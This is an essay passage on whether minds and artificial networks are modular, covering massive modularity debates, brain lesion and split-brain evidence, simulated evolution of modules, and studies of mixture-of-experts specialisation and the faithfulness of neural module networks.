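Evolutionary psychologists soon adopted looser notions of modularity. According to *Modularity in Cognition*, they proposed that reasoning, judgment and decision making might also be modular, a view that became known as massive modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that specialised devices would have solved our ancestors' recurring problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, faster and more reliably than a general one. They concluded that natural selection would have favoured minds with many specialised devices.

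In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives an example that makes specialised mental machinery plausible. A desert ant uses the sun's position and the time of day to work out the direction of food from its nest, and that calculation wouldn't help a child learn English grammar. But specialised knowledge doesn't require specialised machinery. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. Carruthers allows that the same learning method might work for both vocabulary and the shapes of objects.

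Carruthers also makes an argument from design, which is close to Simon's but concerns modification instead of assembly. Evolution changes complex organisms a little at a time, and it can improve one part without wrecking the rest only if the parts can vary separately. He argues that a complex mind must therefore consist of such parts. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie objected that many biological traits don't vary separately. For instance, evolution can't easily change the number of lungs we have, because having two depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. The sizes of different brain areas also seem to vary together. The argument gives some reason to expect the mind's parts to be partially independent, but it doesn't establish how independent they are.

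Carruthers holds that a module's inner workings must be hidden from the rest of the mind, because otherwise any change to them would require changing whatever reads them. The Stanford entry replies that a monitor might work the same way regardless of the details of what it monitors. Minsky's B-brain, which checks for repetition without information about the A-brain's goals, would be a monitor of that kind.

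Carruthers also argues that the brain has to finish its computations quickly, and that a system able to draw on all the mind's information would have too much to search. He concludes that every part of the mind must be cut off from at least some information. Samuels again has a good reply. The brain does have to limit how much information a process consults, but it can do that without limiting what is available to the process, just as someone with a library card can borrow any book but doesn't have to read them all.

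None of this answers Fodor's point about the neighbour's knee. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2001) tried to answer it in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* by proposing that modules compete. In his proposal, every module with a suitable input is ready to run, but the brain lacks the resources to run them all. When you wake up and see that the street is wet, you normally infer that it has rained. But today is the first of the month, when the street gets its regular wash. If that fact is prominent enough in your mind, it wins the competition for resources and you don't infer rain. You have responded sensibly to context without any part of your mind surveying everything you know.

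This works for the street example because the washing schedule is obviously connected to wet streets. It's much less clear why a remark about a knee would become prominent when you are wondering about a holiday. Prominence would have to track relevance, and Fodor said nobody could explain how a mind could manage that. Sperber admitted he had only a vague line of investigation that Fodor hadn't ruled out.

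Carruthers also acknowledges the limits of his modules. He describes a simple module for deciding what to do, which takes an animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then water", where Q might be being at the stream. If the animal can't reach the stream in one move, the module searches for a step that would get it there, and it stops after a fixed number of links. Such a module can use beliefs about any subject, but it does so little with them that the computation stays manageable. Carruthers concedes that human practical reasoning is nothing like this, since people combine all sorts of concepts in all sorts of ways. He suggests that language combines the outputs of the other modules. In another paper, he calls the mind "massively, but by no means wholly, modular", which is much closer to Fodor's view than the slogan of massive modularity suggests.

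The two sides also mean different things by "module". Carruthers begins with the everyday sense of an "isolable functional sub-component", like the tape deck in a hi-fi system, and allows modules to use some outside information. Fodor complained in 2000 that if a module is just a mechanism with its own function, then any box in a psychologist's diagram counts as one. Massive modularity is almost certainly false in Fodor's strict sense and close to trivial in the loosest sense. The version worth arguing about lies somewhere between, and it needs evidence that abilities vary independently. Prinz doubted that they do, because people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange, a favourite candidate for a module, also have other social difficulties. People who do well at one kind of high-level thinking also tend to do well at others. Defenders can explain that by letting modules share components,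 but the more modules share, the less they differ from a general system.

### Specialists with a shared workspace

Fodor raised another difficulty in 2000. If every part of the mind is specialized, some mechanism has to route each piece of information to the appropriate part. That mechanism must be able to handle every subject, so it can't be specialized itself.

The psychologist H. Clark Barrett answered with a comparison to enzymes. In a cell, molecules float in a shared fluid and each enzyme binds to those that fit it, without a dispatcher to route them. Similarly, perceptual systems could put their outputs into a common workspace, and each specialist could pick up whatever matched its template. This removes the need for a dispatcher, but some inputs will fit several specialists and others will fit none, so the mind still needs a way to settle conflicts and handle unmatched inputs.

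Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as an account of consciousness, goes further by making the workspace very small. Many specialised unconscious processes run at once and compete to put information into the workspace. Whatever gets in is broadcast to all the others. Suppose you are driving and chatting with a passenger when a ball rolls into the road. Your visual system's information about the ball wins the competition and becomes available to the other processes. Memory supplies the fact that children run after balls, your foot moves to the brake and you stop talking. According to the theory, becoming aware of the ball is the same thing as this broadcast. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version in which neurons with long-distance connections carry the broadcast.

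A workspace is appealing partly because it needs fewer connections. Connecting 100 specialists directly to one another would take 4,950 links, while connecting each of them to a workspace takes 100. But the workspace is a bottleneck because it can send out only a little information at a time, which fits the common experience of being unable to follow two conversations at once.

The theory is a compromise between Fodor and his critics. The specialists can be as narrow as Cosmides and Tooby propose, yet a fact held by one can reach any other, as Fodor's argument requires. The workspace resembles the consumers in Simon's economy, the one part with strong links to nearly all the rest. But having a way to share the fact about the knee doesn't explain why it would be shared at the right moment. If the specialist with the strongest signal gets into the workspace, the theory has the same gap as Sperber's.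 If the most relevant one gets in, the theory still needs an account of how the brain measures relevance.

### Layers without a centre

Brooks wanted to do without the centre as well. His design, the subsumption architecture, controls a robot with layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer steers away from obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a third sends it toward distant places it can see. A higher layer can suppress or replace signals in a lower one, which otherwise runs unchanged. If the exploring layer fails, the robot still avoids walls. Brooks applied Hora's method to robots by getting each layer working before adding the next.

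Brooks reasoned that a central model of the world takes time to build and soon goes out of date, while a robot can always sense the world again. A robot that keeps sensing and reacting can therefore manage without the model. This argument is persuasive for obstacles, but much less so for anything the robot can't currently sense. A robot searching a house for keys needs a record of the rooms it has already tried, and that record has to affect where it walks, which doors it opens and where it looks. A record shared in this way starts to look like the central model Brooks left out.

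The layers are also less separate than they first appear. Higher layers work by tapping into signals inside lower ones, so their designers have to know how the lower layers work internally, and a later change to a lower layer can disrupt everything above it. Brooks's robots showed that a machine can behave competently without any one part controlling the whole, but they never came close to the kind of reasoning that Fodor thought couldn't be modular.

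### The bitter lesson

All these proposals involve somebody deciding in advance what the parts of a mind should be. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers should stop doing this. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, was writing about how to build machines and not about how brains work. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

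1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, while the benefits of hand-built knowledge level off.
3. Time that researchers spend on one is time they don't spend on the other.
4. So in the long run, systems designed around our ideas of how we think will lose to general methods.

His evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and other features with networks that learn.

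Minsky's theory is an obvious target for Sutton's argument, because its frames, censors and difference-engines are guesses about how we think, and an engineer would have to design a great many of them. Sutton picked his own examples, and a list of successes doesn't show how often general methods failed. But language models, which learned from huge amounts of text with little built-in knowledge of language, have since fit the pattern he described very well.

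The history counts against hand-built knowledge, and a modular design needn't contain much of that. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. People designed that restriction, and it limits which parts of the network can exchange information. The successful Go programs also combined search with a learned way of judging positions, so they had at least two distinct components. Sutton's cases are strong evidence against dividing a machine the way we imagine the job divides, with one part for speech sounds and another for edges, but weaker evidence against deciding which parts can communicate.

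His advice is also compatible with modules that nobody designed. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can "find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and a system that learns this way might become modular if that improves its performance.

Simon's argument gives only limited reason to expect trained neural networks to become modular. Hora did better than Tempus because interruptions destroyed less of his unfinished work. In ordinary training, a network keeps its weights from one adjustment to the next, so an interruption need not undo its progress. The pressure to form modules would have to come from somewhere else. A network might benefit from modules if it must learn new tasks without losing old ones, or if it is penalized for every connection. But training would still set the boundaries according to what improved the network's score, and the resulting modules might not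 match those Fodor listed or the agents Minsky described.

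## Evidence from brains and from simulated evolution

Every connection in a brain takes up space, uses energy and adds delay, so if these demands produce modules, a brain is a good place to look for them. Researchers can study which abilities people lose after a stroke, record which areas respond during a task, and test patients after surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of the brain. None of these methods explains why modules would evolve, so other researchers have turned to computer simulations.

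### Selective losses

In 1882 a teacher and journalist, Mr. L, had his second stroke. After the initial effects passed, he could speak, read, write and hear any noise, but he couldn't understand spoken words. Hickok (2025) writes in *We are still under the spell of split-brain research* that this was the first reported case of word deafness and that fewer than a hundred are on record.

Word deafness is such a narrow loss that recognising spoken words looks like a distinct job, but a distinct job need not be done in one place. Most patients have damage to the auditory areas of both hemispheres, and damage to only one usually isn't enough to cause the condition. Hickok concludes that the two hemispheres share speech perception about equally.

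A single selective loss is fairly weak evidence for a module, because the lost ability may just be the more demanding one. Difficulty alone can't explain a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A, so neuropsychologists look for that pattern.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove encapsulation, which Fodor treated as the most important mark of a module. In the company whose payroll clerks can't see anyone else's files, a fire in payroll would stop the wages and leave the personnel records intact, and a fire in personnel would do the reverse. But the same would be true if the clerks in each office read the other's files every day, as long as they could do their jobs without those files.

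The two abilities may not even have separate parts. Let a and b be the health of two brain areas, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that scores on two tasks are

task 1 = 0.8a + 0.2b

task 2 = 0.2a + 0.8b

Halving a lowers the score on the first task to 60% of normal and the score on the second to 90%. Halving b lowers the first to 90% and the second to 60%. A clinician might well count 90% as normal and report a double dissociation, although both areas contribute to both tasks.

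### Faces and language

The best-known candidate for a module in the cortex is the fusiform face area. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people and found, in 12 of them, a patch that was significantly more active when they looked at faces than at common objects. Kanwisher's team suggested that the area might be specialised for faces, but *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* notes that they didn't rule out a role for other structures.

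Larger studies have confirmed that the fusiform face area is selective for faces. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,053 people and found two separate face-selective patches there, rather than one, in about 69% of hemispheres. The selectivity also seems to matter for behaviour. *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* found in two large samples that people whose fusiform area was more selective for faces were better at recognising them, and that general skill with objects didn't account for the link.

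But an intact fusiform face area isn't enough for normal face recognition. Dricot, Sorger and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for Individual Face Discrimination in Non-Face Selective Areas*, scanned a woman whose recognition was selectively impaired for faces. Her injury had spared the fusiform face area but destroyed another face-selective area in the right hemisphere. A brain area's response weakens when the same thing appears repeatedly. In both the patient and healthy volunteers, an area with no special preference for faces responded more to a series of different faces than to one repeated face, so it distinguished between individual faces. The brain has areas that specialise in faces, but information about faces isn't confined to them.

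Language seems to separate more cleanly from other kinds of thinking. A network of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, responds to written, spoken and signed sentences but not to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming. Evelina Fedorenko's group has done much of this work. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the group asked volunteers to judge whether events were plausible. The language network responded to pictures of events, though less strongly than to sentences describing them. Two people whose strokes had destroyed most of the network did very badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they judged the plausibility of pictured events almost as well as healthy people. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that people can do without it.

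Results from other patients suggest the opposite. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes a card-sorting test in which people must work out the sorting rule. Of all the patients, 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severely impaired comprehension did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well.

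I think the two cases of preserved reasoning should count for more than the cases where language and reasoning were both lost. A large stroke can destroy language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas together, so both abilities can fail even if neither depends on the other. It is much harder to reconcile the view that reasoning depends on language with someone who has lost language and still reasons. But judging a picture is easier than discovering a hidden rule, so the two preserved cases don't settle whether harder reasoning needs language. They also involve adults who had used language for decades, so they provide little evidence about whether a child could learn to reason without it.

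### A decision spread across the mouse brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from nearly the whole mouse brain, whereas most studies of this kind examine a few areas that researchers already suspect are involved. The team, the International Brain Laboratory, trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories on one task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. The team inserted probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas, and recorded 621,733 signals. Many of these combined the activity of several neurons, and only 75,708 clearly came from single neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 of those, from 201 areas.

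The brain's response to the pattern on the screen was fairly local. A signal showing which side the pattern was on appeared in the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in the primary visual cortex after about 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. Only 0.5% of neurons tracked the side of the pattern once the team had controlled for the mouse's choice and other variables.

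Signals about the choice itself were much more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons tracked which way the mouse was about to turn it. Some of the earliest choice signals arose at almost the same time in the thalamus and the cortex. The strongest were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while many areas of the cortex had weaker ones. The team could also read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions, and could tell from nearly all of them whether the mouse had just received a reward.

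Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. That conclusion is too strong if it means that every region with a choice signal helps make the choice. The recordings show where information is present, but a region can be active without being necessary, as Fedorenko's patients illustrate. In earlier studies, researchers sometimes silenced regions with decision-related activity and saw little change in behaviour. The reward signals may largely reflect tongue movements, since they rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the animals' licking.

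The results are still hard to reconcile with a decision module, or with Simon's picture of parts that interact weakly with one another. The team tested whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, and found strong links between pairs from all the major divisions of the brain, mostly in both directions. Such links can arise because two regions receive the same input, so they don't measure how strongly one region drives the other. But they provide no evidence that the brain is made of nearly independent parts.

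The contrast between a local stimulus signal and a widespread choice signal gives some support to Fodor's view that perception is modular and thought is not. But a global workspace that broadcasts its contents would also produce widespread signals. The experiment wasn't designed to decide between these theories, and turning a wheel is very different from forming a belief. Newer probes should help trace the order of events. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two of them to follow how motor decisions emerged across more than 20 regions while mice made complex sequences of licks.

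### What a divided brain can report about itself

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left usually controls speech. An experimenter can therefore give information to one hemisphere and question the other, so these patients offer a rare way to test whether a divided system can report its own workings.

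The most famous result comes from Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, and Gazzaniga describes it in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. The patient then correctly chose related pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When they asked why the left hand had picked the shovel, the left hemisphere had to answer without having seen the snow. The patient immediately said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

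Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for reasons. He also cites a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. Rats learn to guess "top" nearly every time, which is right about 80% of the time. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, the rate expected from guessing "top" at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere plays like the rats, while the left looks for a pattern and always has a theory about what it is.

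Observers can be fooled too. When Gazzaniga flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, and the team thought the hemispheres had combined the words. They then tried "sky" and "scraper", and the patient drew a sky above a scraping tool rather than a skyscraper. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word in turn, and the words were combined only on the paper.

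The silent right hemisphere of a boy known as P.S. could understand questions and answer them by arranging Scrabble letters. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) report that when they asked it what job he would pick, it spelled "automobile race". In speech, he said he would be a draftsman. On one day, the right hemisphere rated a list of words more negatively than the left did, and the boy was difficult to manage. About a month later, the two hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of 16 words, and he was calm. P.S. was a single patient with exceptional language in both hemispheres, so his case shows what can happen after the operation but not what usually does.

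The psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea that such patients have two minds. The University of Amsterdam's *split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) reported strong evidence against two independent conscious perceivers in one brain. Wherever something appeared in the visual field, the patients could report its presence and location, either in words or with either hand. But these patients had undergone surgery many years earlier, as the British Psychological Society pointed out, so they may have learned to compensate.

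Researchers from both sides of the dispute then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that perception is largely split after the operation, while the control of responses stays unified under some conditions. Most patients can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field match, but they can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would join up. The researchers offer several explanations for the remaining unity. Deeper connections that the surgeon spared may carry some information, each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and one hemisphere may pick up cues from tiny eye or face movements that the other causes. They conclude that the evidence can't yet settle whether a patient has one conscious agent or two.

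*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared a patient who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum with three whose surgeons had cut all of it. The three had the classic difficulties sharing information between the hemispheres. The fourth passed every test of vision, touch and language as if nothing had been cut. The team had expected him to combine only visual information, because the remaining fibres mainly connect visual areas. A very narrow channel is apparently enough for the hemispheres to share information, although he had also had nearly six years to adapt and the others no more than three.

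None of this makes the patients' explanations of themselves reliable, whether they have one mind or two. Even *Visual integration across fixation*, from Pinto's side of the debate, reports that a split-brain patient was unaware that his brain had stopped automatically combining the two halves of the visual field, a large change in how it worked. It's less clear how far this extends to people with intact brains. Their speech areas have access to much more information, so the shovel experiment shows that a brain can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often this happens in healthy people.

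### Why modules evolve in simulations

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that modules evolve when the problems in an environment keep changing but are made from the same sub-problems. They evolved simulated logic circuits by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. One goal was to detect when x differs from y *and* z differs from w. Another replaced "and" with "or". Circuits evolved under a fixed goal were tangled. When the goal kept switching, the circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons, and they adapted quickly because a switch required changes only in the part that combined the results.

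A little algebra shows why the goals have to vary in a modular way. Suppose a network turns two inputs into two outputs:

y₁ = p·x₁ + q·x₂

y₂ = r·x₁ + s·x₂

A network with outputs y₁ = px₁ + qx₂ and y₂ = rx₁ + sx₂ is fully modular if q = r = 0, so that each output depends on one input. If the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), any network with p + q = 1 and r + s = 1 meets it, and nearly all of these mix the inputs. If a second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the only network that meets both has p = s = 1 and q = r = 0, which is modular. A population that reaches this network no longer has to change when the goal does. But if the second goal were to turn (1, −1) into (3, 1), the only network that met both would have y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, which mixes the inputs, so changing goals are not enough by themselves to produce modularity. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later worked out the mathematics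 of such a model in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), including why varying goals can also speed up evolution.

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks with alternating goals and found no increase in modularity under any settings.

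*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler explanation that needs no change in the environment. Networks received input from an eight-pixel "retina" and were scored on whether they correctly detected when both the left and right halves contained a target pattern. In one condition, only correct answers helped a network reproduce. In the other, short connections also helped, but connection length counted only a quarter of the time. Each condition ran 50 times, for 25,000 generations per run.

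The team measured modularity with a score, Q. A program finds the division into modules that gives the highest value of

Q = (share of connections inside modules) − (share expected if the wiring were random)

In a network of two equal modules, random wiring would put half the connections inside modules, so Q would be 0.5 if no connections ran between the modules.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
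|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

Selecting for accuracy alone didn't produce modules because accuracy didn't require them. Clune and colleagues searched the range of possible networks and found perfectly accurate ones at every level of modularity. But the perfectly accurate networks with the least wiring were modular, so penalizing connections pushed evolution toward them. The faster adaptation was a side effect, and it depended on the new task having the same two sub-problems as the old one.

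This plausibly explains why brains would have modules, since several studies suggest that evolution has kept their total wiring short. But the simulated networks were tiny, and even with the penalty on connections, 44% of runs didn't separate left from right. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that can't be divided, detecting whether any four pixels were on. The penalty still made the networks more modular than selection for accuracy alone did, though less so than on the divisible task. Clusters in a brain's wiring might therefore exist because evolution has kept connections short, and neuroscientists would still have to find out whether each cluster does a job of its own.

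## Experiments on whether trained networks divide into parts

Artificial networks are much easier to test for modules than brains are, because researchers can read every weight, switch off any neuron, and train the same network again with one thing changed. They can check whether modules appear on their own, whether building them in improves performance, and whether a module does the job its designers named it for.

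### Clusters in the wiring

The simplest test looks only at the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, represented a network as neurons joined by links, where the strength of each link is the size of the weight between two neurons. They called a network clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, which is close to Simon's definition of near-decomposability. A program looks for a good split into 12 groups and scores it by the normalised cut:

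n-cut = Σᵢ (link strength leaving group i) / (total link strength of the neurons in group i)

A lower score means a more clusterable network, and the score is 0 if no links run between groups. If the 12 groups are equal in size and the links are spread evenly across the network, 11/12 of each group's link strength goes to other groups, so the score is 12 × 11/12 = 11. Small networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, when their weights were still random.

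A low score can be misleading because a few very large weights will create clusters wherever they fall. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the network again, usually 50 times. If the original network scores lower than its shuffled copies, the clusters come from how training arranged the weights and not just from their sizes.

Many trained networks passed this test. Small, fully connected networks usually passed if their training had included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Six larger networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs also passed, and were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But a mid-sized image network mostly failed unless its training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes the weakest connections.

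It is harder to tell whether the clusters do separate jobs. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could do this by processing each half separately and combining the results, much like the simulated retinas that Clune and colleagues evolved. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable than the control networks when each was measured relative to its shuffled copies, but their raw clusterability scores were no better. The separable task seems to have affected the wiring, but not by much.

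### What experts specialise in

In a mixture of experts, researchers don't have to search for the boundaries, because the designers have already drawn them. They can simply record what the router sends to each expert. For each word or piece of a word x, the router gives every expert a weight gᵢ, sets all but the highest few to zero, and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Many current models have 64 or more experts in each layer and use six to eight of them at a time. Developers usually add a penalty for using the experts unevenly.

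In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three models and found little sign that experts divide by topic, with some handling law and others chemistry. They sorted 57 exam subjects into nine fields and listed the experts that the router favoured in each. The overlap between two fields' lists averaged about 0.87, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of eight, that means any two fields typically shared seven or eight experts. In each layer they examined closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the router's total weight, whatever the subject.

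When the team suppressed the committee in a single layer of one model, the model's share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and it often gave no answer. The team didn't suppress equally busy experts outside the committee for comparison, so the drop may only show that the model performs badly when a layer loses most of its activity. They also recorded the router's choices at the last word of each question. Multiple-choice questions on different subjects tend to end in similar ways, which could exaggerate the overlap, although the team reports supporting results on ordinary web text.

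Experts may also divide by grammar. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped words by which experts the router chose for them. In a standard model, the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Experts can divide by language too, though how much varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Training details may matter more than router design. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), two kinds of router produced experts with similarly coherent vocabularies when the training recipe was the same.

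Experts may also specialise in small tasks that don't correspond to a subject or a part of speech. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, gave a language model 20 passages in which one expert had contributed heavily to the output, and asked it to describe the expert's job in one sentence. A second model then used the description to predict which of 20 other passages had activated the expert. For most of the hundreds of experts tested, the second model scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Another completes chemical names after fragments such as "-amine", and a third responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

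The team also tested the descriptions of 30 experts from one model by writing new sentences. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, for example, the expert being tested should activate on "the" and make "room" more likely. The model uses only eight of its 64 experts for each word. In most cases the tested expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word, which would happen by chance only one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. That result means little by itself, because an expert chosen at random would be left out 87.5% of the time.

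These findings are compatible if each layer has a few heavily used experts for common words and many less-used ones with narrow functions. *The Illusion of Specialization* describes something like this. Words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly activated the same committee members in at least three of the nine fields, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context. *EMO* also cites work arguing that routing mostly follows the geometry of a model's internal representations, in which case many experts would have no function that a person could name. The descriptions that Herbst and colleagues tested make the strongest version of that view hard to accept. Training seems to produce specialised parts, but few of them match the divisions a human designer would have chosen.

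### Whether built-in modules help

With real data, nobody knows what the ideal division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, got around this by inventing tasks for which they did know. In the simplest, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that indicates which rule applies. It then has to compute

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. If there are eight rules, the ideal modular network has eight modules and uses a different one for each rule.

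The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. Some were unified networks. Others had one module per rule but had to learn when to use each one. In a third group, the choice of module could depend only on the rule label, so the other inputs couldn't interfere with it. In the last group, the researchers assigned each rule to a module.

The networks with assigned modules performed best in most of the comparisons. Modular networks that had to learn their own division generally beat the unified ones, but often only slightly. When there were only a few rules, the unified networks often did about as well and sometimes better.

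The modular networks were perfectly capable of the ideal division, but training didn't find it. Some modules went almost unused, which the researchers call collapse, while others handled several rules at once. One of their measures of collapse is

C = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. C is 0 when every module does an equal share and 1 when some module does nothing. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when a good division would have helped most. Basing the choice of module on the rule label alone helped only a little.

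A penalty for uneven use, like the one in most mixtures of experts, addresses only the first problem. If a router picked modules at random, it would use them all equally and C would be 0, but none would specialise.

EMO, a model by Wang, Bhagia and Min, learns to divide its experts by topic, using the boundaries between documents in its training text. Developers could assign the topics themselves, but Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that this restricts what the model can learn. It would also build in human ideas about how knowledge divides, which Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson. When EMO trains on an article about kidney disease, for example, the router averages its preferences over the whole article and picks a pool of, say, 32 of the 128 experts. Each word in the article must then use eight experts from that pool. An article about an election can have a different pool. Documents on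 the same topic tend to get similar pools, so over a trillion words and word pieces, groups of experts come to specialise in topics such as health or US politics. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the finished model can run on subsets of experts of many sizes.

The team compared EMO with a standard mixture of experts of the same size, trained on the same text:

| | Standard | EMO |
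|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average score) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average score) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Points lost when keeping the most relevant 25% of experts | about 10 | about 1 |
| Points lost when keeping the most relevant 12.5% | about 15 | about 3 |

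Losing ten points is serious for a model that scores 42% on a four-option exam, where guessing would score 25%. EMO's experts, unlike the standard model's, can work without most of the others.

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the two full models perform equally well, but EMO is slightly behind on four of the five measures. Two further models that they trained on about an eighth as much text show small deficits on the same four. Specialisation by topic therefore probably lowers performance, though never by more than two points here. Both models are very small by current standards, so the effect at larger scales is unknown.

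EMO also allowed a preliminary test of whether developers can improve one part of a model separately, as Parnas expected of modular programs. The team trained a group of 32 experts further on their own, then put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but not to the level the 32 experts had reached alone.

### Modules that drift from their labels

The experts that Herbst and colleagues studied got their labels after training, from a model that had seen what they responded to. In a neural module network, the designers name the modules first and rely on training to make the names accurate. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network runs a small program:

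1. A module called "find" gives every box drawn around an object a probability of containing a dog.
2. A module called "filter" takes those probabilities and lowers them for any dog that isn't black.
3. A module called "count" estimates how many dogs there are and how many black dogs.
4. A module called "equal" compares the two numbers. If they match, the sentence is true.

This looks like an ideal system for an overseer, because every intermediate step has a name and an output that people can inspect. But the usual training rewards only the final answer. Suppose the network has to say how many black dogs are in a picture of two black dogs and a brown one. It has to compute

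count(filter(find(picture)))

Suppose a network with a "find" module and a "filter" module is asked about the black dogs in a picture of two black dogs and a brown one. It will get the right answer if "find" locates all three dogs and "filter" removes the brown one, or if "find" locates only the black dogs and "filter" changes nothing. Training on answers can't distinguish between the two, but someone who inspected the second network would conclude that it had overlooked a dog.

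*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measures how often this happens. The researchers marked the correct output of each module by hand for 536 examples. They gave the network the correct program each time, so any mismatch had to come from the modules. They then used an F1 score to measure how well the modules' outputs matched the hand-marked ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes that other software had proposed.

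| Network | Correct answers | Agreement with labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unified network | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, with a flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a restricted "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with practice on individual steps | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with words also stripped of context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

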